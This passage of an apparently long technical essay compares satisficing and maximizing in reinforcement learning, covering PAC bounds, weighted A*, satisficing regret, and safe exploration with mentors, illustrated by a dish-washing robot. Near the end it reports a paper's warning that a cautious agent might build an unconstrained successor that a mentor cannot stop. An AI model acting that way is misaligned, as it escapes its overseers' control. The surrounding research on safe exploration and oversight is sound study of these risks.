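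Their algorithm, UBEV, meets this standard, and its only setting is δ. Like R-MAX, it is optimistic, but it keeps using new data and replans after every episode. It adds a bonus to its estimate for each action, and the bonus shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log log n / n), where n is the number of times it has tried that action in that situation. Confidence ranges that shrink at this rate can hold at all times at once. Removing the stopping rule from an older algorithm such as Delayed Q-learning would not achieve this, because its confidence ranges are reliable for only a limited number of episodes.

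UBEV satisfies the PAC standard at every ε without being given a level of acceptable loss. Here ε is only the threshold the analyst uses to count the learner's errors. A designer might still want to set ε to decide when to end the search, since UBEV has no stopping rule and someone who needs a policy to inspect and install has to stop the learning at some point.

The other setting, δ, is harder to eliminate. Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee both a finite PAC bound for small ε and an expected regret that grows more slowly than the number of steps. To have a finite bound, the robot must eventually stop trying the action that looks worse. There is then some chance that it has given up on rinsing in a kitchen where rinsing is better, and it will lose the same amount on every plate after that. A designer who accepts a positive δ accepts this risk, so I think δ is more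 of a concession than ε.

### Where the number comes from

If ε represented a preference, a designer should be able to choose it by asking what loss would be acceptable. But Brunskill's *How Close is Close Enough?* treats choosing ε as one of the difficulties of using PAC algorithms. Brunskill argues that in robotics the aim is usually to pick the right action, and the exact value of that action matters little.

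Brunskill's own algorithm therefore takes only δ from the user and finds the accuracy it needs as it runs. It samples each action a few times, calculates how wrong its value estimates might be, and checks whether an error of that size could change which action looks best. If it could, the algorithm collects more samples. On a test problem with nine states, it stopped after 100,000 samples per state-action pair, when the possible error was about 0.15. If the user had fixed ε at 0.01 in advance, the PAC bounds would have required more than a million.

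The user can also set ε to the smallest difference in value worth caring about, so that the algorithm doesn't spend time separating nearly equal actions. This preference is reasonable, but it is a kind of indifference. Someone who doesn't care about differences below 0.15 gives up nothing by ignoring them, whereas Slote's fairy-tale hero admits that more money would be better.

In practice, the choice of ε can have nothing to do with preferences. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (Kawaguchi, 2016) compared several algorithms on standard test problems and found that the PAC-MDP ones did well only when ε was so large that their guarantees were meaningless. In a five-state problem where no policy can be worth more than 20, performance became reasonable once ε was that large. In a simulation of HIV treatment, a PAC-MDP algorithm worked reasonably well with ε = 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion,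 which was more than the best total reward anyone obtained. An experimenter who chooses that value is reducing exploration rather than deciding how much of the simulated patient's health to give up.

### Five below the best, or at least 95

Even a carefully chosen ε is a different standard from Simon's aspiration level. Suppose the designer expects the best policy to be worth 100. If that is correct, a tolerance of ε = 5 and a threshold of M = 95 accept exactly the same policies. If V* turns out to be 200, a policy must be worth at least 195 to fall within the tolerance, but still only 95 to meet the threshold.

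A learner doesn't know V* at the start, so the two standards also require it to learn different things. It can confirm that a policy is worth at least 95 just by trying that policy for long enough. To confirm that the policy is within 5 of the best, it has to rule out any policy worth more than 100, which requires some information about all the alternatives. Simon's seller can accept $15,000 without any idea of the highest price in town. This difference seems to me the strongest reason not to treat ε as an aspiration level.

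Some researchers have given learners an absolute standard instead. In *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Markov Decision Processes* (Hajiabolhassan and Ortner, 2025), the learner accepts any policy whose average reward is above a given level. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner observe that many tasks can be done well in many ways, none of which stands out as the best.

An absolute standard may be out of reach, whereas an ε-optimal policy always exists, because the optimal policy is one. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) studies how a simple satisficing rule behaves when no option meets the standard. The rule multiplies each arm's share of past tries by its average reward minus the aspiration level, and picks the arm with the highest score. When every arm is below the level, all the scores are negative and an arm with few tries has a score closer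 to zero, so the agent keeps going back to arms it has neglected.

If the canteen robot's level is 1, only perfect washing will satisfy it. Scrubbing falls short by 0.05 and rinsing by 0.2, so the scores balance when the robot scrubs four plates in five, and it will keep rinsing the remaining fifth forever. With a level of 0.9 it would settle on scrubbing, so in this case the higher level results in dirtier plates.

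Shinriki and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with eight arms and a level no arm could reach, and regret grew linearly. Regret was lower when the agent reduced the level in response to the data, much as Simon's seller lowers the asking price when no buyer meets it. They also tested a level halfway between the best and second-best arms. Only the best arm can satisfy that level, so satisficing becomes equivalent to maximizing. Satisficing with a relative standard also becomes equivalent to maximizing when ε is small enough.

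### A benchmark the learner can reach in time

An agent may have no realistic chance of finding an ε-optimal policy in the time it operates, even if one exists. Kawaguchi therefore changes what the agent's performance is measured against. The resulting standard is PAC-RMDP(h), where R stands for "reachable" and h is a number of further observations.

At any moment the agent has an estimated model of what each action does. The h-reachable models are those it could arrive at after h more samples of each action in each state, whatever those samples turned out to be. The h-reachable optimal value is the value of the best policy in the model formed by choosing, for each action, the reachable model closest to the truth. This value replaces V* in the guarantee, so after a polynomial number of steps the agent must be within ε of it with probability at least 1 − δ. A second condition rules out hopeless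 learning methods by requiring that some polynomially large h bring the h-reachable optimal value within ε of V*. At that h, the agent is within 2ε of V* and so satisfies PAC-MDP.

Kawaguchi's algorithm for small problems acts as if the next h tries of any action would all turn out as well as possible. Suppose h = 3 and the canteen robot's first scrubbed plate comes out dirty. Three imagined successes would raise its estimate of scrubbing's success rate to 75%. If the robot then finds that rinsing works 80% of the time, it may rinse forever. Measured against the old benchmark of 9.5, this robot loses 1.5 points and makes a mistake at every plate. It makes no mistakes by the new benchmark, which is about 8, the best value it could reach with three more samples of each action. With h = 100, the imagined successes would keep the estimate for scrubbing high enough for the robot to try it again,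 and the benchmark would return to about 9.5.

In exchange, the designer gets an algorithm that stops exploring earlier. Its optimism fades in proportion to h/n after n tries of an action, while PAC-MDP algorithms have to explore until an error that shrinks with 1/√n is small enough. After 10,000 tries with h = 10, h/n is 0.001 and 1/√n is 0.01. In a test where a car has to back away from a hill to build up speed before climbing it, the version with h = 10 earned the highest total reward. The PAC-MDP algorithm reached the top several times but kept exploring to make sure its policy was nearly optimal.

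Kawaguchi's agent still chooses whatever looks best to it, so it resembles Simon's chess player, who cannot find the optimum, more than Slote's hero. Kawaguchi also draws the comparison with Simon, noting that bounded rationality usually concerns limits on calculation, while PAC-RMDP concerns limits on learning. PAC-RMDP shares a weakness with Simon's approach, because the strength of its guarantee depends on the choice of h. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian's theory of bounded optimality avoids this because it defines the goal as the best program that the available hardware can run. But finding that program is a hard optimization problem, and Kawaguchi notes that there are very few successful examples.

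## What does an agent save by settling for good enough?

Settling for good enough can save an agent computation or data. It saves computation when the agent knows everything about its task but lacks the time to work out the best plan, and it saves data when the agent has plenty of time to calculate but too little experience to know which action is best.

### Finding a route with less searching

Suppose the canteen robot has to carry clean plates from the sink to a cupboard, and it has a complete map. A standard way to find the quickest route is A*, which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968. For each place n that the search has reached, A* adds g(n), the time taken by the quickest route found so far from the start to n, and h(n), an estimate of the time from n to the goal. It keeps the places still to be explored on an open list and always explores the one with the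 lowest total next, stopping when that place is the goal. If h is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates, the resulting route is the quickest one.

Weighted A*, which Ira Pohl introduced in 1970, multiplies the estimate by a weight w of at least 1:

f(n) = g(n) + w·h(n)

A larger w makes the search favour places near the goal, so it heads for the goal and spends less effort comparing ways to start.

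The robot can reach the cupboard in 12 seconds through the dining hall or in 10 seconds along a corridor with three corners. In this example, its estimates of the time remaining are always one second too low, except at the cupboard.

| Place | g | h | f with w = 1 | f with w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Hall door | 8 | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| First corner | 2 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Second corner | 4 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
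| Third corner | 6 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Cupboard, by the corridor | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Cupboard, through the hall | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

Ordinary A* explores the sink and all three corners, then returns the 10-second route. With w = 2, the search explores the sink and then the hall door, because the door's score of 14 is lower than the first corner's 16. Exploring the door adds the cupboard to the list with a score of 12, which is also below 16, so the search stops. It has explored two places instead of four, and its route takes two seconds longer.

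The route can never cost more than w times the optimum. Holte, Majadas and colleagues (2019), in *Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A*'s Suboptimality (Extended Version)*, set out the usual proof. Let C be the cost of the route that the search returns and C* the cost of the cheapest one. Until the search ends, the open list always contains some place n that lies on a cheapest route and that the search has already reached as cheaply as possible. For that place,

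g(n) + w·h(n) ≤ w·(g(n) + h(n)) ≤ w·C*

The first step holds because w is at least 1, and the second because h does not overestimate. Since h is zero at the goal, the goal's total is C. The search picks the goal only when nothing on the list has a lower total, so C ≤ w·C*.

With w = 2, the guarantee would have allowed a 20-second route. Holte and colleagues note that the same inequality holds at every stage of the search, which gives a tighter bound afterwards. The highest total the robot explored was the sink's 18, so 18 ≤ 2C* and no route can take less than 9 seconds. The robot therefore knows, without finding the best route, that its 12-second route is at most a third longer.

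Plans are usually much closer to optimal than the guarantee requires. Holte and colleagues ran weighted A* on 568 planning-competition problems, using six ways of computing h and weights from 1.2 to 16. For five of the six, at least half the plans were optimal at every weight, and three quarters were less than 15% above the optimum. But they used only problems that other programs had already solved optimally and that weighted A* could solve within half an hour at every setting, so plans for harder problems might be worse.

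The evidence on time is less systematic. According to *Anytime Heuristic Search* (2011), weighted search often finds a nearly optimal solution in a small fraction of the time needed to find an optimal one. Suboptimal search can also need much less memory, according to *Best-First Heuristic Search for Multicore Machines* (2014). *BnB-ADOPT* (2014) applies the same weighting to problems in which several agents choose settings to minimise the total cost. In its worked example, the weighted method takes three cycles instead of the exact method's nine, and ends with a suboptimal cost of 18.

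Weighting is not guaranteed to save time, because a large weight w leads the search into dead ends that look close to the goal.

The proof also depends on exploring places in strict order of f. Programs that search on several processors at once break that order, so they must explore or rule out every remaining place before they can guarantee the factor w. Searching from both ends also needs a different stopping test. *Bidirectional Bounded-Suboptimal Heuristic Search with Consistent Heuristics* (2025) supplies a proof for a two-ended version published in 1993 without one.

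### "Satisficing" planners give no bound

Weighted A* is bounded-suboptimal because the user knows in advance how far from the optimum the answer can be. Planning researchers use "satisficing" for something weaker. A satisficing planner returns a plan that reaches the goal, with no limit on how far that plan is from the optimum. Many such planners then look for better plans, but a user who stops one early may get a plan that sends a robot carrying plates on a long, unnecessary detour.

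A satisficing planner is free to use any estimate that leads it to the goal quickly, including one that often overestimates. A bounded-suboptimal planner has less freedom because it has to establish a lower limit on C*, usually from an admissible h.

A satisficing planner uses Simon's two-valued scale and counts every plan that works as satisfactory. The weight w is a tolerance that moves with the optimum, like ε, except that w is a ratio, so neither is a fixed threshold. If the owner needs the plates in the cupboard within 15 seconds, the robot's 12-second route is fast enough, but the guarantee for w = 2 would also have allowed a route that was too slow.

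### Why a maximizer keeps checking

A robot that has to learn how well scrubbing and rinsing work has a different problem. No matter how well scrubbing seems to work, rinsing might work better, and the robot can find out only by rinsing.

Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that this checking can never stop altogether. Their theorem covers learners that do reasonably well on every bandit problem, meaning that their regret always grows more slowly than any power of T, the number of tries. In the long run, such a learner must try each inferior arm at least about ln T / d times. Here d measures how easily one can tell the arm's results from those of the best arm. For arms that either succeed or fail, with success rates p and p*,

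d = p ln(p/p*) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p*))

In the canteen, d is about 0.14. The robot must therefore rinse about 99 of the first million plates and 148 of the first billion. Each rinse loses 0.15 points, so the robot's regret is about 15 points after a million plates and 22 after a billion.

The logarithm comes from the number of rinses the robot needs before it can safely give up rinsing. Suppose it has rinsed n plates and 80% came out clean. In another kitchen, where rinsing works slightly more than 95% of the time and is the better action, results this poor would occur with a probability of roughly e^(−0.14n). A robot that gave up rinsing there would lose a little on every later plate. To keep this loss from dominating its expected regret, the robot must reduce that probability to about 1/T, which takes ln T / 0.14 rinses.

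### Regret against a threshold

Satisficing regret measures reward against the threshold M instead of the optimum. Each step adds max(M − μ, 0), where μ is the mean reward of the arm the learner picks. With M = 0.9, each rinsed plate adds 0.1 and each scrubbed plate adds nothing.

Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023) prove in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* that satisficing regret can stay below a fixed limit forever, provided that at least one arm has a mean above M. The robot now only needs to know whether scrubbing's mean is above 0.9, not whether rinsing is better. It can learn this by scrubbing, which adds no satisficing regret. The chance that scrubbing's observed average is still below 0.9 after n plates shrinks exponentially with n, so these chances add up to a finite number. The robot should therefore expect to turn away from scrubbing only a limited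 number of times.

Reverdy and colleagues had already shown that regret can stay bounded for a learner that accepts less than certainty, but they claimed that it must grow with log T for a learner that judges arms by their true means alone. Michel and colleagues trace this claim to a theorem about learners that have to find all of the best m arms, whereas a satisficer needs only one arm above M.

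Their algorithm, SAT-UCB, builds on a standard method called UCB, for "upper confidence bound". UCB adds a bonus to each arm's average and picks the arm with the highest sum. The bonus shrinks as the learner tries the arm and slowly grows while the learner neglects it. SAT-UCB works as follows:

1. Try every arm once.
2. If any arm's average is at least M, pick one of those arms.
3. Otherwise, if any arm's average plus bonus is at least M, pick one of those at random.
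4. Otherwise, pick the arm with the highest average plus bonus, as UCB does.

If M is unreachable, the last step limits ordinary regret to logarithmic growth, as in UCB. Both results assume that the arms' reward distributions never change and that extreme rewards are rare.

Let Δ be how far an arm falls below the threshold M, and let G be how far the best arm exceeds M. SAT-UCB's satisficing regret is at most the sum of Δ + 2/Δ + 7Δ/G² over all arms below M. In the canteen, where Δ = 0.1 and G = 0.05, this limit is about 300 points.

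A finite limit can still be high. The main term in the standard analysis of UCB allows about 89 ln T rinses, or 8.9 ln T points of satisficing regret. This exceeds the finite limit of 300 only after more than 100 trillion plates, so the ordinary maximizer has the better guarantee for any real canteen.

SAT-UCB looks better in simulations. Michel and colleagues tested it on 20 arms, with mean rewards from 0 to 0.95 and M = 0.8, and averaged the results over 100 runs. Its satisficing regret levelled off, while the regret of UCB and several other methods kept rising. When they set M above every arm's mean reward, SAT-UCB usually did slightly worse than UCB because it explored more at the start.

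A simpler version called SAT-UCB+ leaves out the random choice in step 3. It did better than SAT-UCB in most of these experiments, but it has no proven constant limit. The random choice matters to the proof because it gives a satisfactory arm as many tries, on average, as each unsatisfactory one. (An earlier draft did include a proof for what was essentially SAT-UCB+, until a reviewer found an error in it.)

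In the worst case, a satisficing learner still has to explore every arm, but how much it explores no longer depends on how long it runs.

### When the saving survives

The 2/Δ term makes the limit infinite when the options form a continuum. If the robot can set its water pressure anywhere on a dial, some settings will fall just short of M. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2024) avoids this problem with an algorithm called SELECT. It runs an ordinary learning algorithm for a while, picks at random one of the settings that algorithm used, and tests it repeatedly. SELECT keeps the setting until a cautious estimate of its mean falls below M, then starts another round. Its limit depends on how far the best setting exceeds M, not on how close the settings below M come to it.

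An agent with a limited budget also risks running out early. If scrubbing uses hot water and the tank has to last all day, even a policy that uses the right amount on average may empty it too soon through bad luck. In ordinary regret, excellent plates in the morning can make up for dirty ones in the afternoon, but satisficing regret counts every shortfall. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2026) holds part of the budget in reserve and still obtains a constant limit on expected satisficing regret if some policy meets both the threshold and the budget.

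Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, prove that a single unannounced change in the arms is enough to make regret grow with log T again, even if some arm is above M at all times. If scrubbing suddenly starts to fail, the robot has to decide whether the arm has changed or it has had a run of bad luck. A robot that reacts to short runs will repeatedly abandon good arms over a long life, so it has to wait for longer runs as T increases, and it loses points while it waits. Constant regret is still possible if one arm stays satisfactory throughout and no satisfactory arm ever becomes unsatisfactory.

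Treating each policy as a bandit arm scales poorly to tasks with many states, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner instead give algorithms designed for MDPs. If some policy exceeds the threshold, these algorithms' regret against it stays constant.

### Risk-sensitive Satisficing

Shinriki and colleagues studied a satisficing rule called Risk-sensitive Satisficing (RS). Its original form multiplies by an arm's number of tries instead of its share of all tries, which doesn't change how the arms rank. When several arms reach M, the rule favours those tried most often.

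Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018) argue in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* that RS eventually settles on arms whose mean is above M, if there are any. On average, each try changes an arm's score by the arm's mean minus M. With M = 0.875, scrubbing gains 0.075 per plate and rinsing loses 0.075, so a robot that starts by rinsing will eventually stop.

Their second result is that even ordinary regret, measured against the best arm, stays finite if M lies halfway between the best arm and the second best. For the canteen, their formula gives a limit of 4.3 points, well below the 15 that Lai and Robbins's theorem implies for a maximizer after a million plates. The RS robot starts with a number that separates the two success rates, an advantage that Tamatsukuri and Takahashi call a type of "cheating". The theorem concerns learners without that information, so the two results are compatible.

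The derivation is not fully rigorous, since it treats the numbers of tries as fixed and the tries as independent. The simulations stayed within the calculated limit. Even with success rates of 50.1% and 49.9%, RS was picking the better arm in nearly every run after a million steps.

Shinriki and colleagues also compared RS with SAT-UCB+ in their eight-arm simulations, published in November 2026. RS had lower ordinary regret when M was halfway between the best two arms. In the other setting, M was 1, which was out of reach, and RS with a fixed M never stops exploring in that case.

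A version that lowers M as evidence comes in had lower regret than SAT-UCB+ in both settings. As a baseline, Shinriki and colleagues also ran Thompson sampling, a maximizing method that draws a plausible success rate for each arm and picks the arm with the highest draw. They do not claim that RS beats it.

The adjustment keeps M slightly above the best average so far, and the margin shrinks as evidence against the other arms accumulates. Suppose M starts at 1 and the canteen robot has seen success rates of 95% for scrubbing and 80% for rinsing. After 20 rinses, M is about 0.96, and the robot will not rinse again until it has scrubbed about 330 plates. After 50 rinses, M is barely above 0.95, and the robot will not rinse again until it has scrubbed about 54,000.

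At that pace, the number of rinses grows roughly as ln T / 0.14, which is the rate that Lai and Robbins found for maximizers. I think this weakens the case for calling the adjusted rule satisficing, because once M follows the best average, the robot is searching for the best arm.

### Choosing something easier to learn

A designer can also change what the agent tries to learn. In *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (2018), Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy consider agents that discount future rewards, so the gains from a long search may never make up for the rewards lost during it. They measure regret against an action whose expected reward is D below the best. With a discount factor of α, aiming for that action gives up at most D/(1 − α) in total discounted reward and lets the agent stop searching sooner.

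The saving can be large when there are many options. Suppose the robot has 1,000 detergents to choose from, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being within ε of the best. If each is equally likely to be the best, naming the best one takes about 10 bits of information, while naming the first acceptable one on the list takes about 4.7. With a million detergents, naming the best would take about 20 bits, but naming the first acceptable one would still take about 4.7. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) uses a target of this kind to derive a regret bound that depends on how common acceptable actions are and need not grow with the total number of actions. The bound includes a term εT because an agent that settles for an ε-optimal action may lose up to ε at each of the T steps.

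In that example the designer chooses the target. Dilip Arumugam and Van Roy have the agent work out a suitable target for itself, using rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with compressing data when some error is acceptable. The agent is uncertain about Q*, the true value of each action in each state. In state s, it looks for a target action Ã, possibly random, that solves

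minimize I(Q*; Ã) subject to E[(max over a of Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, Ã))²] ≤ D

The mutual information I(Q*; Ã) is the number of bits of information the target Ã contains about the true values Q*. The constraint limits the expected squared loss from taking Ã instead of the best action to at most D. The target is the optimal action when D = 0, while a very large D lets the agent pick actions at random without learning anything. In between, the agent ignores distinctions that would take a lot of experience to learn and make little difference to its reward.

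Their 2022 algorithm for MDPs required the agent to plan with a complete model of its environment, which is impractical in large tasks. *Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Gummadi and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to neural networks. It builds on randomized value functions (RVF), a method in which the agent draws a plausible version of Q* at the start of each episode and acts as if it were true. The adapted agent draws several versions at each step and computes the best trade-off between information and loss. A parameter β replaces D, and a higher β puts more weight on performance.

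They trained agents in two small grid worlds, one with a single goal and one with several goals, where more distant goals gave larger rewards. In a third test, the agent started where three rivers met and could swim up any of them to a reward at the far end. The river with the strongest current had the largest reward. Depending on β, the agent either learned to reach that reward or settled for a smaller one up an easier river. With one value of β, the agent learned the optimal behaviour faster than RVF did, so limiting what an agent tries to learn can help it even when it ends up at the optimum.

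These environments are tiny compared with the web-shopping tasks that Arumugam and colleagues give as motivation, and one of the grid-world tests used only three training runs per agent. The designer has to tune β separately for each problem, and the tuning itself uses experience. Arumugam and colleagues leave open exactly how data efficiency affects which satisficing behaviours the agent learns. Their agent also does more computation at every step than RVF does, which partly offsets the benefit of any data it saves.

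## What do these guarantees miss when mistakes cannot be undone?

A robot that washes a plate badly loses a fraction of a point and moves on to the next plate. All bandit problems are like this, because one bad try never affects the reward available on the next. In an MDP, though, a single action can lead to a trap, a state from which the agent can no longer reach good outcomes.

Suppose the canteen robot has a safe job that earns 0.5 points a step forever, and the designer has told it so. Next to the sink is a lever that nobody has tried. Pulling it once permanently sets the robot's earnings to either 1 point a step or 0. With γ = 0.99, the safe job is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50, a good lever is worth 100 and a bad one 0.

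If the lever is bad and the robot pulls it straight away, it loses 50 units of discounted reward, which is all it could have earned. By Kakade's definition, this is a single mistake. V* is 50 when the robot pulls the lever but 0 one step later, because no policy can earn anything from the resulting state. The robot then earns nothing for ever without making another mistake. *Success Probability of Exploration* (2016) points out that the count of mistakes covers only the states a learner visits.

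R-MAX pulls the lever at once because it values any untried action at the ceiling of 100 and a step of the safe job at no more than 0.5 + 0.99 × 100 = 99.5. Other PAC-MDP learners must also pull a good lever with probability at least 1 − δ, because a robot that never pulls one is 50 below V* at every step, so its mistakes never end. Good and bad levers look the same until someone pulls them, so the learner must pull a bad one with the same probability.

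The designer may strongly suspect that the lever is bad. If it has a 1% chance of being good, pulling it is worth 1 point on average and leaving it alone is worth 50. But the guarantee has to hold in every MDP, including the unlikely one where the lever is good. A lower starting estimate for the lever would stop the robot from pulling it, but the guarantee would then fail in that MDP.

Counting mistakes can favour a trap that the learner knows about. A robot that expects to make 10,000 mistakes while learning to work in a difficult kitchen could pull a lever it knows is a trap and make only one. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, observe that in some unrealistic classes of environments, the algorithm that makes the fewest mistakes would head for a trap. They regard this as a failure of the criterion. Their own algorithm doesn't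 do this, so its bounds in such environments tend to be poor.

### Counting from the start

One could instead compare the robot's earnings with the most it could have earned from the beginning. A bad pull then counts as a loss of the full 50, but no learner can guarantee a small loss by this measure. A robot that pulls with probability p expects to lose 50p if the lever is bad and 50(1 − p) if it is good. Its worst-case expected loss is smallest when it tosses a coin, and is then 25. This loss grows in proportion to the horizon, reaching 250 with γ = 0.999. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar pair of environments to show that every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of them.

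Most regret bounds rest on assumptions that exclude irreversible mistakes. Some assume that the agent can recover from any state, and others that it is reset after each episode. He, Zhou and Gu measure regret from the learner's current state, so, like Kakade's count, their measure compares a trapped agent only with the best it can still do from inside the trap. According to Kosoy, algorithms with sublinear regret of this kind, in sufficiently general environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter. The robot has to learn about the lever without pulling it, and practising in a simulator helps only if the simulator includes the lever.

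### Asking an adviser

In Kosoy's setting, the agent can either act or delegate the step to an adviser, whose action it then observes. The adviser must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and in every state it must have at least some minimum probability of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. The second condition is weak, and in a kitchen without traps, even an adviser that acts at random meets both.

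The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser. It then works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval, draw a hypothesis according to its current probability and plan to follow the policy that is optimal if it is true.
2. Before each action, check whether the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, take it. If not, delegate.
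3. Update the probabilities after each step, and discard any hypothesis whose probability falls below a cutoff η.

Suppose the robot thinks the lever is equally likely to be good or bad. It believes the adviser would pull a good lever 5% of the time and never pull a bad one. Whenever the robot draws the "good lever" hypothesis, it wants to pull, but the adviser would never pull under the other hypothesis, so the robot delegates. If the adviser pulls, the lever is good and the robot earns 1 point a step from then on. After the adviser has declined 43 times, the probability of a good lever is below 10%, and with η = 0.1 the robot then stops asking and keeps the safe job. The robot never pulls an untested lever itself, but if the lever is good, there is an 11% chance that the robot gives up on it.

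Delegation eventually becomes rare because the agent learns from it. The agent delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about what the adviser might do, so the adviser's choice helps, on average, to tell them apart, and a finite list of hypotheses leaves a limited amount to learn. Kosoy proves that if the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) becomes 10,000 times longer, the upper bound on total regret grows by a factor of 1,000 and the typical number of delegations by a factor of 10. The share of reward lost therefore shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows. These results apply only to finitely many states and hypotheses, and the designer has to tune the algorithm to γ in advance.

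Being able to ask a mentor for help isn't generally enough to prevent catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that without further assumptions, any algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They avoid this result by assuming that the agent could learn the mentor's policy if there were no danger.

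In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend this to tasks with infinitely many states, where an agent may never see the same state twice. They assume that the mentor's action in one state is nearly as good in a similar one. Their agent asks for help when it is considering an action that the mentor has not shown it in any sufficiently similar state. It also occasionally asks at random. To measure regret, they run the agent and the mentor separately from the same starting point, so if a robot pulls a bad lever, the effects on every later step count towards its regret.

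Over T steps, both the regret and the number of requests grow no faster than about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this bound allows about 32,000 requests over a million steps when n = 1, and more than 500,000 when n = 10. The agent must also measure the distance between states perfectly, and Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

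The two guarantees use different benchmarks. Kosoy's agent approaches the optimum because its adviser sometimes shows it the best action. The later agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as its mentor, so if the mentor never touches a good lever, the agent can also leave it alone and have no regret by that benchmark.

### Pessimism about whatever is new

R-MAX assumes the best about an untried action, whereas the agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) assumes something close to the worst. The agent assigns a probability to each world-model in a possibly infinite list. At each step it selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β, then finds the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models.

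With β = 0.95 and even odds on the lever, both models are in the set. The worst case for pulling is 0 per step, so the agent prefers the safe job. If the "bad lever" model has only a 3% probability, the other model's 97% exceeds β by itself, so the set leaves out the "bad lever" model and the agent pulls. So 1 − β works much like δ, as the amount of doubt the agent may ignore.

An agent this cautious would learn little on its own, so it sometimes defers to a mentor. It samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates the reward the mentor would get in that world. It defers if that reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor.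 For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two safe actions, the agent learns to favour the one that gives more reward.

Under their safety theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause any given event that a program can recognize within set limits on time and memory. The proof uses an imaginary world that is identical to the real one until the event occurs, after which all rewards are zero. Until then, no observation can favour the real world over the imaginary one. If β is high enough to keep the imaginary world in the set, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers to the mentor. The designer doesn't have to describe the event, and the mentor only has to avoid causing it, even without recognizing the danger.

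The probability of failure is at most (1 − β) divided by the prior probability of the imaginary world. If that prior is one in a million, a 1% limit requires β to be within one hundred-millionth of 1. The general agent is also intractable to compute.

### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, April 2026) proposes a simpler way to make an agent cautious. All real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, for some large L. After a long run of ordinary rewards, the agent believes that trying something new could gain it little and lose it a great deal.

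At step t, the agent chooses who acts:

1. If a mentor is in the middle of a turn, it continues.
2. If the agent's best policy has a predicted value of −1 or less, a mentor acts for one step. (Values here are averages per step.)
3. With probability t^(−1/3), a randomly chosen mentor takes over for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps, so that the agent can learn from it.
4. Otherwise, the agent takes the action with the highest expected reward.

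With L = 99, the agent prefers the safe job to the lever if it sees more than a 0.5% chance that pulling the lever leads to −99 per step forever. If every option carries at least a 2% chance of this outcome, the predicted value is −1 or less and a mentor steps in. The −1 is a fixed threshold, like Simon's aspiration level, but it determines whether the agent or the mentor acts. When the predicted value is above −1, the agent is an ordinary maximizer.

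The safety theorem rests on a measure of novelty. A moment is novel if a short computer program could read the history so far and halt at exactly that point. The agent's prior gives some weight to worlds in which every reward after such a moment is −L, and the shorter the program, the greater the weight. It follows that the maximizing policy never triggers an event before a mentor does, provided that

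L ≥ 2^(K + C)

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes the event and C is a constant. Each extra bit in the description doubles the L required.

Ebtekar and Cohen also show that the expected number of steps on which the −1 threshold brings in a mentor is at most L/(1 − γ) times ln(1/w), where w is the prior probability of the true world. With L = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and a world that takes 100 bits to describe, the limit is about 7 million steps.

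Under the capability theorem, the agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor on only about T^(2/3) of the first T steps. Like Kakade's count, this compares the agent with the mentor from the agent's current situation. The theorem would therefore still hold if the agent fell into a trap where the mentor could do no better, and only the safety theorem rules this out. The agent's reliance on mentors also fades slowly. With γ = 0.99, mentors choose about 70% of the actions around the millionth step and 4% around the trillionth.

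The guarantees require that the agent's hypotheses include the true world and that rewards are never negative. The safety theorem also uses a universal prior over all computable worlds, and no computer can calculate that prior exactly. The mentors must also never cause the bad event themselves, even when they take over in a situation that the maximizing policy created.

The agent treats good and bad novelty alike, so it cannot reach a simple unprecedented outcome that its mentors could not reach, however desirable. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the same constraints. A mentor who then takes control of the original may be unable to stop the successor.

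### Putting the tolerance on human welfare

In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) apply ε and δ to social welfare instead of to a reward the designer made up. They combine the utilities of everyone in a society into one number for each state, then take the discounted sum of these numbers over time. A policy is "probably approximately aligned" if, from any state, its expected welfare is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ.

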